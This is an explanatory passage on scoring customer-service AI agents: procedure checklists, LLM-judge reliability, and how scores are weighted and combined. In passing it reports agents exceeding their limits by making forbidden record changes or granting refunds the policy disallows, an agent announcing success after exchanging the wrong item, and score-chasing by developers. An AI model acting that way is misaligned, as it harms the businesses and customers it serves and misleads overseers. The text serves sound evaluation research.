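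CXBench has a rule of this kind too. In its insurance tasks, the agent must read a summary of the customer's policy before it checks the caller's authority. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this order comes from company workflow, not from the regulations they cite. Agents broke the rule in 47 of the 466 false-passes. Without it, Qwen3.6-Plus would have met both standards on 24 tasks instead of 18.

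The main argument for scoring procedure is that some steps are legal duties. A bank must give the Regulation E notice even if the customer is in a hurry. Good outcomes also don't show that a safeguard is unnecessary. Most people who call about an account own it, so an agent that never checked identity would usually do no harm. The check protects against the rare caller who is lying, and a benchmark whose simulated customers are all honest can't measure the harm of skipping it.

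Both sides are right about different steps, so the checklist should record where each step comes from. An agent that omits a legally required notice should fail, even if the rest of the call goes well. A small deduction is enough for missing a step that is only the company's preference, and the checklist should allow every acceptable way of doing that step. SOPBench already allows alternatives for some steps. For example, its driver-licensing office accepts either a password or a social security number as proof of identity. CXBench's rule cards name their sources, but breaches of company workflow and breaches of the law count the same in its score.

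Even a legal duty can become stricter when researchers turn it into a test. In CXBench, an agent would fail if it gave the Regulation E notice just after the customer confirmed the draft, although the customer would still have heard the notice during the same call.

Company preferences probably don't account for most of the program's objections in CXBench. Yu and colleagues removed each of the 35 rules that agents had broken, one at a time. Excluding GPT-4o-mini, only three removals raised any model's score, and none by more than five points. But they tested only the program's rules, and most of the 466 false-passes came from the judge's checklist alone, so it is still unclear how many involved a legal duty.

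## Scoring the quality of the conversation

An agent can read every legally required notice and still sound scripted or ignore what the customer just said. Benchmarks therefore also score interaction quality, meaning how natural, coherent, accurate and considerate the agent's replies are, whether or not it completes the task. LLM judges produce almost all of these scores. Recent studies have found that some judges are nearly always consistent in their verdicts but miss some of the most serious mistakes.

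### Eight qualities and their weights

VoiceAgentEval scores each reply on eight qualities, with the judge giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Xu and colleagues derived the qualities from what a good model should be able to do and from failures in real calls at Meituan, the Chinese delivery company that led the work.

| Quality | Weight | 2 points | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.20 | Colloquial and concise, like a human agent | Formal or mechanical |
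| Coherence | 0.20 | Follows from the conversation and moves the task on | Irrelevant, confused, or repeats polite closing phrases |
| Hallucination handling | 0.20 | Deals smoothly with gaps in the brief and invents nothing | Contains anything that is not in the brief, such as a made-up phone number |
| Redundancy | 0.10 | Short and polite | Over 50 characters of needless text, or too many questions at once |
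| Emotional richness | 0.10 | Notices negative feelings and responds with care | Ignores clear anger or anxiety |
| Intent understanding | 0.10 | Works out what a vague or sarcastic customer means | Misses what the customer means |
| Noise resistance | 0.06 | Stays on task when the customer is incoherent | Loses the thread |
| Safety | 0.04 | Stays steady under abuse or questions about company secrets | Could cause a conflict or an incident |

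The published scores run from 0 to 1, so the score for a reply is presumably

quality = Σ *wᵢ* × *mᵢ* / 2,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of a quality and *mᵢ* is its mark.

Xu and colleagues gave the first three qualities 60% of the weight because they consider them critical on business calls. They set the other weights by how often each kind of fault does harm in practice and how much it matters to the business. Safety has the lowest weight, perhaps because few customers ask about company secrets. But an otherwise perfect reply that leaks a secret still scores 0.96.

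The marks for hallucination handling also mix accuracy with style. An agent that answers "I don't know about this" has invented nothing, but it gets only 1 point because the phrase is stiff.

All these scores are based on written text. Xu and colleagues define 15 more measures for spoken calls, such as the share of words the speech recognizer gets wrong, whether the agent stops talking within half a second of an interruption, and how natural its voice sounds. They report no results for these measures, so their ranking of 12 models covers only what the agents wrote.

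### Marking one reply

In the benchmark's sample call, the bank has promised Zhang Qiang an answer within three days and failed to deliver it. He tells the agent not to make him wait another three days. The agent replies that it understands his urgency, promises a clear conclusion within three working days, and offers daily updates.

Under the rubric, the reply might earn these marks:

- **2 points** for redundancy and hallucination handling, because the reply is short and contains nothing outside the agent's brief.
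- **2 points** for noise resistance and safety, because the customer's message is clear and raises no safety issue.
- **1 point** for naturalness and emotional richness, because "I understand your urgency" is a stiff way to answer an angry man.
- **1 point** for coherence, because the answer is on topic but clashes with the request.
- **1 point** for intent understanding, because the agent noticed that he was in a hurry but missed that he was objecting to this very deadline.

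The four full marks contribute 0.40 and the four half marks 0.30, for a score of 0.70. A more generous judge might accept the tone, find the answer relevant, and take off a point only for intent, which would raise the score to 0.95.

The agent took the deadline from the bank's script, which prescribes an investigation within three business days, so it had no authority to offer anything faster. It could still have admitted that this was the same wait as last time and explained what would be different.

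*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta that separates an agent's own failures from gaps in the information the business supplied, because different people have to fix each kind of problem. VoiceAgentEval's rubric doesn't separate them, so a bank that saw a low score for this reply wouldn't know whether to change the agent or the script.

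Another weakness is that the rubric has no "not applicable" option for noise and safety, so a reply apparently earns a tenth of the total just because the customer spoke clearly and asked nothing sensitive. This may be one reason the 12 models' quality scores are so close together. They range from 0.83 to 0.96, and eight are above 0.92.

### One reply at a time

The judge needs the whole conversation to score procedure, because a required step can come at any point in the call. To score quality, Xu and colleagues have the judge rate one reply at a time, arguing that an LLM judge becomes less accurate when it has to assess many aspects at once. This is a better reason to score the eight qualities separately than to score each reply separately.

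Scoring each reply separately applies single-turn scoring to a multi-turn test. The judge treats the conversation so far as the prompt and marks the agent's next message as the answer. This makes faults easy to locate, but the marks then have to be combined, and averaging them can hide a ruinous reply among good ones.

The agent in the sample call sends ten replies. Suppose nine are perfect and the tenth promises a made-up compensation payment. The tenth reply scores 0 for hallucination handling and 0.80 overall, so the call averages 0.98. If the tenth reply leaked a company secret instead, the call would average 0.996.

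When a conversation fails, a few turns are often mostly responsible. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) used three language models to rate how much each turn in failed conversations and agent runs contributed to the failure. Across five datasets, the models gave high ratings to only about 4% to 14% of turns, and the first highly rated turn typically came after the halfway point. These ratings depend on the judgment of LLMs, but leaving out any one of the three models changed the results little.

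Some faults show only when the replies in a conversation are read together. In one example, a customer named Zhang Qiang asks three times why 200 yuan left his account, and each time the agent promises to find out. Each reply is acceptable by itself. Luo and Gao list similar faults, such as asking again for information the customer has already given or contradicting an earlier promise, so they judge whole conversations.

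In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied such faults in an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's built-in judge scored conversations on intent, brand voice and personalization. Human reviewers found 30 recurring faults, and half of them, such as losing track of the cart, did not fit any of these categories. In one conversation, the customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The built-in judge classified this type of case under brand voice, but detecting the danger requires comparing the allergy with what is already in the cart.

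The judge's comments identified more problems than its marks showed. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 comments about problems with carts or order confirmations, but it filed 113 of them under brand voice. None of these comments made a conversation fail, because the software that gave the final verdict never used the judge's marks. The low detection rate in the study's title therefore reflects this software flaw as well as the judge's errors, and it comes from one small company's product.

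VoiceAgentEval could have a similar problem with its categories. The closest category for a forgotten promise is coherence, and to notice it a judge would have to remember the promise while marking a later reply.

A judge can also score a part of the conversation that is longer than a single reply. Gholami and colleagues split each ToolTurns dialogue into its three requests. A program first marks the clear failures, and then a judge decides whether the agent fulfilled each remaining request. Each part keeps the agent's question, the user's answer and the resulting tool call together, but the judge could still miss a contradiction between the first request and the third.

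### What 90% agreement leaves out

Xu and colleagues report 90% consistency between their judge and human experts on the quality marks. They don't define consistency, so a 1 from the judge and a 2 from an expert might count as consistent. They also don't name the judge model, give the number of replies or experts, or report separate figures for the eight qualities, although experts probably agree more easily about length than about empathy. They reached 90% by revising the judge's instructions in response to the experts' feedback so, as with CXBench's judge, the figure may not hold for new conversations.

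The figure also lacks a baseline. If the experts gave 2 points to 90% of replies and 1 point to the rest, the average would be 0.95, close to the best models' scores. A judge that gave every reply 2 points would then agree with the experts 90% of the time.

Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each mark. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the judge and the experts both gave 2 points to 90% of replies and 1 point to the rest, they would agree by chance 82% of the time, and 90% agreement would mean a kappa of only 0.44.

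Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated percentage agreement and kappa for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two answers, 85% agreement with people corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of this gap is probably an artifact, because the 85% excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap between the two measures averaged only about 10 points.

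Norman and colleagues also show that a judge can be consistent and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when it repeated a test, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, when 50% would have been fair. A judge that scores single replies can't have this bias, but its consistency is no better evidence that it is right. A judge that does well on one test may also do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers.

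Luo and Gao recommend measuring how often a judge is right about both faulty and sound conversations. Their net detection rate is the share of real faults the judge flags minus the share of sound conversations it flags by mistake. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0. The rate also shows how much a judge understates the difference between two agents. If one agent has faults in 20 more conversations per hundred than another, a judge with a rate of 0.5 will report a difference of about 10, provided its error rates are the same for both agents.

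Zhou and colleagues reported enough about GPT-5's screening for careless participants to allow such calculations. One of the researchers checked 51 conversations by hand. GPT-5 had rejected 9 of the 11 bad ones and 6 of the 40 good ones. Its raw agreement with the researcher was therefore 84%, compared with 78% for accepting everyone, and its net detection rate was 0.67. VoiceAgentEval does not report enough about its judge to allow the same calculations.

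Researchers can also test a judge by planting a flaw in a conversation. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of conversations about the same documents and put a single flaw into one turn of one conversation, such as the assistant contradicting an earlier answer or forgetting an instruction from the start. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw, so it rarely gets credit by guessing. The performance of the 21 judges varied greatly, and the weaker ones tended to name the same kind of flaw every time. The method works best for flaws that occur in a specific turn, so it is less useful for qualities such as warmth.

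### Ratings from people who played the customer

After each chat, Zhou and colleagues asked the 451 people who played τ-bench customers whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether they would use it again. Participants could also answer that company policy had prevented the agent from completing the task and that the agent had explained this clearly.

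Participants' answers had little relation to the result of the final-state check. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the episodes that failed the check and in at most 67% of those that passed, since they judged the other 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of the agent's efficiency and manner were also nearly the same for both groups of episodes.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check doesn't capture what users care about. It doesn't measure tone or effort, but the participants may often have been wrong about whether the agent completed the task. An agent that exchanged the wrong item and announced success could easily have satisfied them. The check is sometimes wrong too, because some of its answer keys contain errors. The study doesn't establish how much of the disagreement between the participants and the check comes from each cause.

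The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations. It was slightly stricter than the participants about task success but much more generous about the experience, especially about whether the agent seemed human. Answers to that question (no, partially or yes) span only two points, and GPT-5.1's average was 1.11 points higher, so the participants' average must have been below "partially". GPT-5.1 also overestimated their willingness to use the agent again, by 0.83 points on a five-option question.

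The chat page displayed some of the agent's intermediate steps, which may have made its answers look wordy and lowered the participants' ratings. The gap is still a reason to doubt VoiceAgentEval's marks for naturalness, which make up a fifth of the quality score and come from an LLM that took no part in the call.

### A consistent judge that passes almost everything

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) applied several graders to the same 2,160 episodes of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, judged every transcript twice. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the final-state check in only 56.2%.

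A judge that passed every episode would have done almost as well, because the check passed 53% of them. GPT-4.1-mini nearly did this, passing 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the check failed. Its kappa works out to about 0.07.

To find out which grader was right, two human reviewers labeled 120 of the episodes. They saw the policy and the agent's changes to the records, but not the graders' verdicts. The final-state check matched the reviewers' judgment of whether the agent had handled the task correctly in an estimated 82% of all episodes, while the judge matched it in an estimated 58%.

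In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent changed records it should have left alone, for example by cancelling a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. The judge passed all 11 when it read shortened transcripts and 10 when it read full ones. With the policy in its prompt, the judge passed all 11 with either kind of transcript.

Im also tried stronger judges and a simple program that checks only whether the agent changed the records when the task called for a change and left them alone when it didn't. The table shows the results on the 120 episodes, with the net detection rate calculated from the previous two columns.

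| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changing records caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) | Net detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 | 0.23 |
| Simple program | 0 | 24 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Final-state check | 0 | 40 | 9 | 0.59 |

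GPT-5.6 Sol was a much better judge than the two older models, but it still passed more than half of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11, but it also marked 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right as failures.

The simple program caught every forbidden change because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for no change, which is the same condition the program checks. It caught only 13 of the other 42 wrong decisions, because it doesn't check whether the agent changed the right record in the right way. Someone must also specify in advance whether each request should lead to a change.

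The reviewers' labels aren't a perfect standard either. The two reviewers, Im and a colleague, agreed on whether the agent had complied with the policy in 65% of episodes at first and 74% after clarifying the rule. On this question, no grader did better than answering "compliant" every time. All the judges came from OpenAI, and 11 forbidden changes are too few to estimate rates precisely. A judge with a detailed checklist, like the one in CXBench, may do better than one giving a single verdict.

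These results help explain the survey. The participants and GPT-4.1-mini relied mostly on how the conversation seemed to go, and both accepted most of the episodes that failed the check. Im's reviewers compared the agent's actions with the policy and usually agreed with the check.

### What each grader can see

Suppose two agents each handle the customer with the economy ticket. The first politely gives in and cancels the ticket. The second correctly refuses, but is curt and never explains the rule. The graders would probably respond as follows.

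| Grader | Main evidence | Courteous but forbidden refund | Correct but curt refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | The records at the end | Fails it | Passes it |
| LLM judge of single replies | One reply and what came before it | Gives high marks | Gives low marks |
| LLM judge of the whole conversation | The transcript, sometimes with the policy | Often passes it | May notice the missing explanation |
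| The customer | Her own experience | Is pleased | Is annoyed and may think the refusal is wrong |
| Trained reviewer | The transcript, the policy and the agent's actions | Fails it | Accepts the decision but faults the manner |

Only the trained reviewer is likely to catch both faults, but reviewers are too slow to read every episode. A company could have them read only the episodes where the cheaper graders disagree, though that might still be a lot of work. In Im's study, the judge passed about 430 of the 2,160 episodes that both the final-state check and the simple program had failed.

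## Combining the scores into one number

A company may have to choose between the agent that courteously gives the economy passenger a forbidden refund and the agent that curtly refuses her. The first scores higher on courtesy, and the second scores higher on correct procedure. To rank them, a benchmark needs a formula that combines the scores, and any such formula sets how much courtesy counts relative to correct procedure. Researchers have chosen this weighting by asking users, by following convention and by using their own judgment.

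### Weights fitted to users' satisfaction

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to let users decide. Their method compares spoken dialogue systems, such as automated timetable lines, with the formula

performance = α · N(κ) − Σ *wᵢ* · N(*cᵢ*)

Here κ measures task success, or how well the facts that the system and the user exchanged match the facts the task called for, corrected for chance like Cohen's kappa. Each *cᵢ* is a quantity the system should keep low, such as the number of utterances in the conversation. N converts each measure into standard deviations from its mean, so that seconds and utterances can go into the same sum. Researchers have people use the system and rate their satisfaction, then use linear regression to find the weights α and *wᵢ* that best predict the ratings.

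Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data for 16 users of two train-timetable agents. Agent A averaged 0.83 for task success and agent B only 0.66. But A's conversations contained 27 utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings, compared with about 10 for B. The regression gave

performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs)

Agent A was better at the task but scored −0.44 overall, while agent B scored 0.44, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The invented users minded repairs about twice as much as they valued success.

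The method's main advantage is that readers can see where the weights come from and dispute them. Walker and colleagues rightly warned against applying the weights to other agents or tasks. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), when researchers fitted the formula on one system and tried it on another, the quality of the predictions depended heavily on the system. The formula also failed to distinguish between different groups of users. Even so, the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes PARADISE as still a common baseline more than two decades later.

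Customers of business agents can also be satisfied when they have been badly served. The people who played τ-bench customers were happy with most of the episodes that failed the final-state check. A regression on ratings like theirs would give correct records almost no weight. It would probably also favor the forbidden refund, since the passenger is delighted with it and the airline doesn't rate the episode.

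### The combined score used with MultiWOZ

A simpler formula became common with MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations between people playing tourists and information clerks. Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *MultiWOZ*, used three measures:

- Inform, the share of conversations in which the system offered a suitable hotel, train or other item;
- Success, the share in which it also supplied everything the tourist asked about;
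- BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a reply shares with the human clerk's reply.

Their paper reports the three separately. Mehri, Srinivasan and Eskenazi (2019), in *Structured Fusion Networks for Dialog*, credit them with the formula that later papers used to add the measures up:

combined score = BLEU + 0.5 × (Inform + Success)

The language and task halves of this score have very different ranges, although the formula appears to weight them equally. Inform and Success can approach 100, but BLEU rarely gets near that because it compares each reply with only one of many good ways to word it. In the experiments by Mehri and colleagues, even a component given the ideal content for each reply reached a BLEU of only 28.97.

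In their results, one system's high task scores make up for a very low BLEU. The system, which other researchers had trained by rewarding it for completing tasks, had an Inform rate of 80.5%, a Success rate of 79.07% and a combined score of 81.19. Subtracting the average of Inform and Success leaves a BLEU of about 1.4, so its replies had almost no phrasing in common with a human clerk's. A version without that training had a BLEU of about 20.8 but completed fewer tasks, and the formula ranks it lower, at 78.73. A low BLEU alone doesn't prove that replies are bad, but Mehri and colleagues describe degenerate output as a known result of this kind of training.

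Totals computed with the same formula aren't always comparable. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (2021) re-evaluated 13 MultiWOZ systems and found that research groups had prepared the data and computed the three measures in different ways.

### VoiceAgentEval's total

VoiceAgentEval's total also combines task and language, using the checklist score for procedure and the eight-part score for replies:

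total = 0.55 × task-flow compliance + 0.45 × interaction quality

The leader in the published table, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-32k, scored 0.8331 and 0.9554, which gives a weighted total of 0.4582 + 0.4299 = 0.8881. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table shows how a total behaves but is little help in choosing an agent to buy now. The last column ranks the models by the lower of their two scores.

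| Model | Task-flow compliance | Interaction quality | Total | Rank by lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Doubao-1.5-32k | 0.8331 | 0.9554 | 0.8881 | 2 |
| 2. GPT-4.1 | 0.8204 | 0.9568 | 0.8818 | 3 |
| 3. Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8339 | 0.9248 | 0.8748 | 1 |
| 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8016 | 0.9578 | 0.8719 | 5 |
| 5. Qwen3-32B | 0.7986 | 0.9510 | 0.8672 | 6 |
| 6. GPT-4o | 0.8072 | 0.9258 | 0.8606 | 4 |
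| 7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7764 | 0.9283 | 0.8448 | 8 |
| 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7544 | 0.9530 | 0.8438 | 10 |
| 9. DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7683 | 0.8821 | 0.8195 | 9 |
| 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.7522 | 0.8944 | 0.8162 | 11 |
| 11. DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7767 | 0.8250 | 0.7984 | 7 |
| 12. Kimi K2 | 0.7095 | 0.8894 | 0.7904 | 12 |

Xu and colleagues don't publish the experiments behind this split, just as they don't for the weights inside task-flow compliance, so readers can't tell why task flow gets 0.55 rather than 0.50 or 0.70. They can, however, change the weights to see which positions in the ranking depend on them.

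### Changing the weights

Let *w* be the weight on task flow, with 1 − *w* on interaction quality. Claude Sonnet 4 leads GPT-4.1 by 0.0135 on task flow and trails it by 0.0320 on quality, so it moves ahead when

0.0135*w* > 0.0320(1 − *w*),

which means a *w* above about 0.70. The same calculation for other pairs shows that:

- Claude Sonnet 4 overtakes Doubao only if *w* is above about 0.97;
- GPT-4.1 overtakes Doubao only if *w* is below about 0.10;
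- Gemini 2.5 Pro overtakes Claude 3.5 Sonnet if *w* is below about 0.53;
- Gemini 2.5 Flash overtakes Claude Sonnet 4 if *w* is below about 0.505.

A change of weights is therefore very unlikely to affect first place. But third and fourth place would have swapped if Xu and colleagues had weighted the two scores equally, and so would seventh and eighth.

Doubao leads GPT-4.1 by 0.006, which may be due to chance. The benchmark has 150 customers, and the paper gives no standard errors. If each model had one call with each customer and its scores varied from call to call with a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between the two models' totals would have a standard error of about 0.012, about twice that lead. The standard error would be somewhat smaller if both models tended to score lower with the same customers.

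### Stated weights and effective weights

If every model had the same task-flow score, that score wouldn't affect the ranking, whatever its weight. So a weight of 0.55 doesn't by itself mean that task flow accounts for 55% of the differences between models.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally when she evaluates her staff. If the three scores are uncorrelated and the variance of the publication scores is seven times that of each of the others, publications explain 7/9 (78%) of the variance in the total, and the other two explain 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for the last figure, but its own formula gives 1/9.) It would then be sensible for her staff to spend their time on publications, even though the dean thinks she values the three equally. The paper also examines six real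 indices, including two university rankings, and often finds a large gap between stated and actual importance.

One measure they describe, the effective weight, is

*εᵢ* = cov(*y*, *wᵢxᵢ*) / var(*y*),

where *y* is the total, *xᵢ* is one of the scores and *wᵢ* is its stated weight. For the 12 models, the effective weights are 0.53 for task flow and 0.47 for interaction quality, very close to the stated ones. This is because the two columns have similar spreads, with standard deviations of about 0.035 and 0.039.

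However, that agreement depends on a single model, DeepSeek-R1, whose quality score is far below the others. Among the other 11 models, the effective weights are 0.65 for task flow and 0.35 for quality. Effective weights depend on the models being scored as well as the formula, so they can change whenever the benchmark adds a model.

### What a weighted sum lets through

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how much gain on one score makes up for a loss on the other. With weights of 0.55 for task flow and 0.45 for interaction quality, an agent that loses 0.10 on task flow can make it up by gaining about 0.12 on interaction quality. Specialists in composite indicators call such a formula compensatory. It suits a company only if the company would accept that trade.

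If the refund procedure has 12 steps, five of them key, the formula ranks the courteous agent above the curt one. The courteous agent misses only one key step, refusing the refund. Its task-flow compliance is 0.8845 and its conversation score is perfect, so its total is 0.94. The curt agent follows every step but scores only 0.70 for its replies, so its total is 0.87. The courteous agent would also beat every model in the table, even though it granted a refund it should have refused. Neither part of VoiceAgentEval's total checks the business records, so no other score would correct the ranking.

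An agent that scores zero on the order of its steps but perfectly on everything else would have a task-flow compliance of 0.70 and a total of 0.835, higher than four of the 12 models. On a finance call, such an agent could disclose the account details first and verify the caller's identity last.

An agent that converses perfectly but makes no progress on the task would get 0.45. In practice it would probably get a little less, because the coherence rubric includes whether a reply advances the task. An agent that leaks a company secret in one of ten otherwise perfect replies loses 0.0018.

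These are worst cases. The real table contains milder ones, such as Qwen3-32B ranking above GPT-4o although it followed procedures slightly less well. With real models, a weighted sum mostly decides the order of those that perform similarly. The worst cases matter because a developer who trains or tunes an agent to raise its total will look for the easiest points to gain, and good manners may well be easier to improve than difficult refusals.

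### Averages that penalize a weak score

Some formulas make compensation harder without forbidding it. The most common is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. With VoiceAgentEval's weights, it would be

total = (task-flow compliance)^0.55 × (interaction quality)^0.45

An agent that converses perfectly but makes no progress on the task now scores 0 instead of 0.45. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates organizations on how economically they use language models, can compute its totals both ways. It treats a large gap between the two totals as a warning that high scores on some measures are offsetting a low score on another in the organization's arithmetic average.

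Switching to the geometric mean leaves the ranking of the 12 models unchanged. Their scores all lie between 0.71 and 0.96, and the two kinds of average give almost the same results over so narrow a range. The geometric mean also has little effect on the agent with a zero for order, whose total falls only from 0.835 to 0.82, because an ordinary weighted average has already combined that zero with other scores inside task-flow compliance. To stop high scores from making up for low ones, designers would have to change the formula at every level where this happens.

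*PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that read images, uses the harmonic mean, which penalizes the weakest score more heavily than an arithmetic or geometric mean does. Across its 42 models, the ranking correlates at 0.94 or better with the rankings from an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean or the lowest score alone. This suggests that the choice of formula has little effect on the overall ranking, though individual models could still move several places.

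The harshest rule of this kind takes the lowest score as the total. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) compares 13 ways to build an index of wellbeing, including this rule and a compromise that averages the lowest score with the mean of all the scores.

In VoiceAgentEval, all 12 models score lower on task-flow compliance than on interaction quality, so taking the lower of the two scores ignores interaction quality completely. DeepSeek-R1 rises from 11th to 7th under this rule, although it has the lowest score for interaction quality. The rule also treats 0.80 as equally good on either measure, when among these models it would be a good score for task-flow compliance and the lowest for interaction quality. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) advises putting measures on a common scale before combining them. Two scores that both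 run from 0 to 1 can still be on different scales if one judge marks more generously than the other.

### All-must-pass rules

An all-must-pass rule allows no trade at all. CXBench applies one both within its procedure score and when it combines procedure with outcome.

If Yu and colleagues had averaged the two verdicts, each false-pass would have earned half a point. The overall score would then have been at least 41.5% instead of 13.8%.

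An obvious drawback of the rule is that it loses detail. An agent that met 14 of 15 requirements and an agent that met none both get 0, so a developer can improve an agent for months without changing its score. The OECD similarly objects to indices that record only whether a country is above a threshold, because the threshold is arbitrary and the rule discards how far above it each country is. VoiceAgentEval's table shows how arbitrary a threshold can be. If a company required an average task-flow compliance of 0.80, five models would qualify. Qwen3-32B, fifth by total, would miss by 0.0014, while GPT-4o, sixth by total, would qualify.

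Strict rules also magnify the grader's mistakes. Suppose an agent meets all 15 requirements, but the judge wrongly fails each one 2% of the time, independently. The agent would pass 74% of its episodes (0.98¹⁵). Under a graded checklist with equal weights, the same errors would lower its average score by two points out of 100. Stricter rules therefore need more accurate judges, and LLM judges of procedure are not yet very accurate.

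### Sales calls and regulated filings

Which rule is better depends on whether a strength in one part of the call can really make up for a weakness in another.

On a sales call, a strong score on one measure can often make up for a weak score on another. An agent that forgets one of the suggested selling points but listens well may still get the sale, or leave the customer willing to take another call. A weighted sum can reflect the value of this partial progress. A company could set the weights from its own records by measuring how strongly each score predicts sales. This would apply the PARADISE method with revenue in place of satisfaction, and the warning about carrying weights over to other tasks would still apply.

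When an agent files a payment dispute for a bank customer, a friendly tone can't make up for omitting the notice that Regulation E requires. Requiring the agent to pass every item on the checklist suits this case better, provided the checklist leaves out steps that are only the company's preference.

Most business calls contain both kinds of step, which is an argument for a mixed rule:

total = *G* × (0.55 × task-flow compliance + 0.45 × interaction quality),

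where *G* is 1 if the agent completed every compulsory step in that call and 0 if it missed any. The sample call with Zhang Qiang shows one benefit. Its task-flow compliance depended heavily on how the judge treated half-finished steps. With identity verification as a compulsory step, the total is 0 however the judge treats them, and the judge has only to establish whether the agent asked for the ID digits and phone number.

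The test for compulsory steps has to apply to each call separately, because a minimum average score is much weaker protection. An agent that skipped the identity check in one call out of ten but did everything else perfectly would still average about 0.99 for task-flow compliance.

The average under a mixed rule combines how often an agent completes the compulsory steps with how well it scores when it does. An agent that completes them in 90% of calls and averages 0.80 on those calls scores 0.72. So does an agent that completes them in 80% of calls and averages 0.90, although it misses a compulsory step twice as often. Readers need the separate figures to see this difference.

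### Publishing the parts

A single number can help people who have to pick an agent. They will have to rank the agents somehow, and if they are comparing a dozen columns of scores, they will weigh them by instinct, perhaps differently each time. A published formula at least applies the same weights to every agent.

But the separate scores are often more informative than the total. In VoiceAgentEval's table, Doubao beats eight of the other 11 models on both scores, so no choice of weights could put any of those eight ahead of it. The other three, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each beat it on at least one score. A buyer can see this from the two columns without accepting anyone else's weight for courtesy.

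*Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) weights its dimensions equally because its researchers found no evidence that any of them mattered more. It presents the total as a descriptive summary rather than a general measure of quality. *PRISM-VLM* also releases the average for each item, so that a team with different priorities can compute its own total.

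VoiceAgentEval's table reports only the two main scores, task-flow compliance and interaction quality. It doesn't break compliance into key steps, all steps and order, or interaction quality into its eight parts. A sales manager can recompute the ranking with different weights for the two scores, but a bank can't use the table to rank agents with the identity check made compulsory.

Average scores for each part don't show how often an agent passes on all of them. If an agent passes on procedure in 80% of episodes and on conversation in 80%, it may pass on both in anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many of the failures fall in the same episodes. Only the results for each episode give the actual figure, and anyone who has them can combine the scores by whichever rule suits their business.

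## Checking that results hold across domains and sub-scenarios

A benchmark's average also mixes different kinds of work. VoiceAgentEval's total covers both bank complaints and gym memberships, so an agent can do well overall but badly on the calls a particular company needs. Designers usually group tasks into domains (broad lines of business, such as banking) and sub-scenarios (kinds of task within a domain, such as loan collection). Scores can differ so much between domains that a good result in one is weak evidence of how the agent will do in another.

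### How far a result reaches

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of a benchmark's bank-complaint calls. A bank may want to know whether the agent would do as well with other complaining customers, on other kinds of bank call, or in another line of business, and each question needs different evidence.

| The agent would do as well with | What the test has to sample | What VoiceAgentEval has |
|---|---|---|
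| New customers in a known sub-scenario | Many customers with different facts and manners | 5 customers per sub-scenario |
| New sub-scenarios in a known domain | Many sub-scenarios from that domain | 5 sub-scenarios per domain |
| New domains | Many domains, including some the developers never saw | 6 domains |

A thousand more complaint calls would give the bank a precise figure for complaints but tell it nothing about loan collection.

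Evidence about new domains takes the most work to collect. A language model can generate hundreds of simulated customers, but each domain needs its own procedures, and often its own records and tools. Designers also choose domains by hand rather than at random, so predicting results in a new domain requires assuming that it resembles the chosen ones.

### VoiceAgentEval's grid

VoiceAgentEval's six domains are customer service, sales and marketing, human resources, finance and risk control, research and data collection, and proactive care and notifications. Each domain has five sub-scenarios with five customers each, for a total of 150 calls. Xu and colleagues say that one of the benchmark's main aims is to test whether models perform consistently across domains, because the domains make different demands. In a complaint call, for example, the agent has to calm an angry customer, while in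 a survey call it has to stay neutral.

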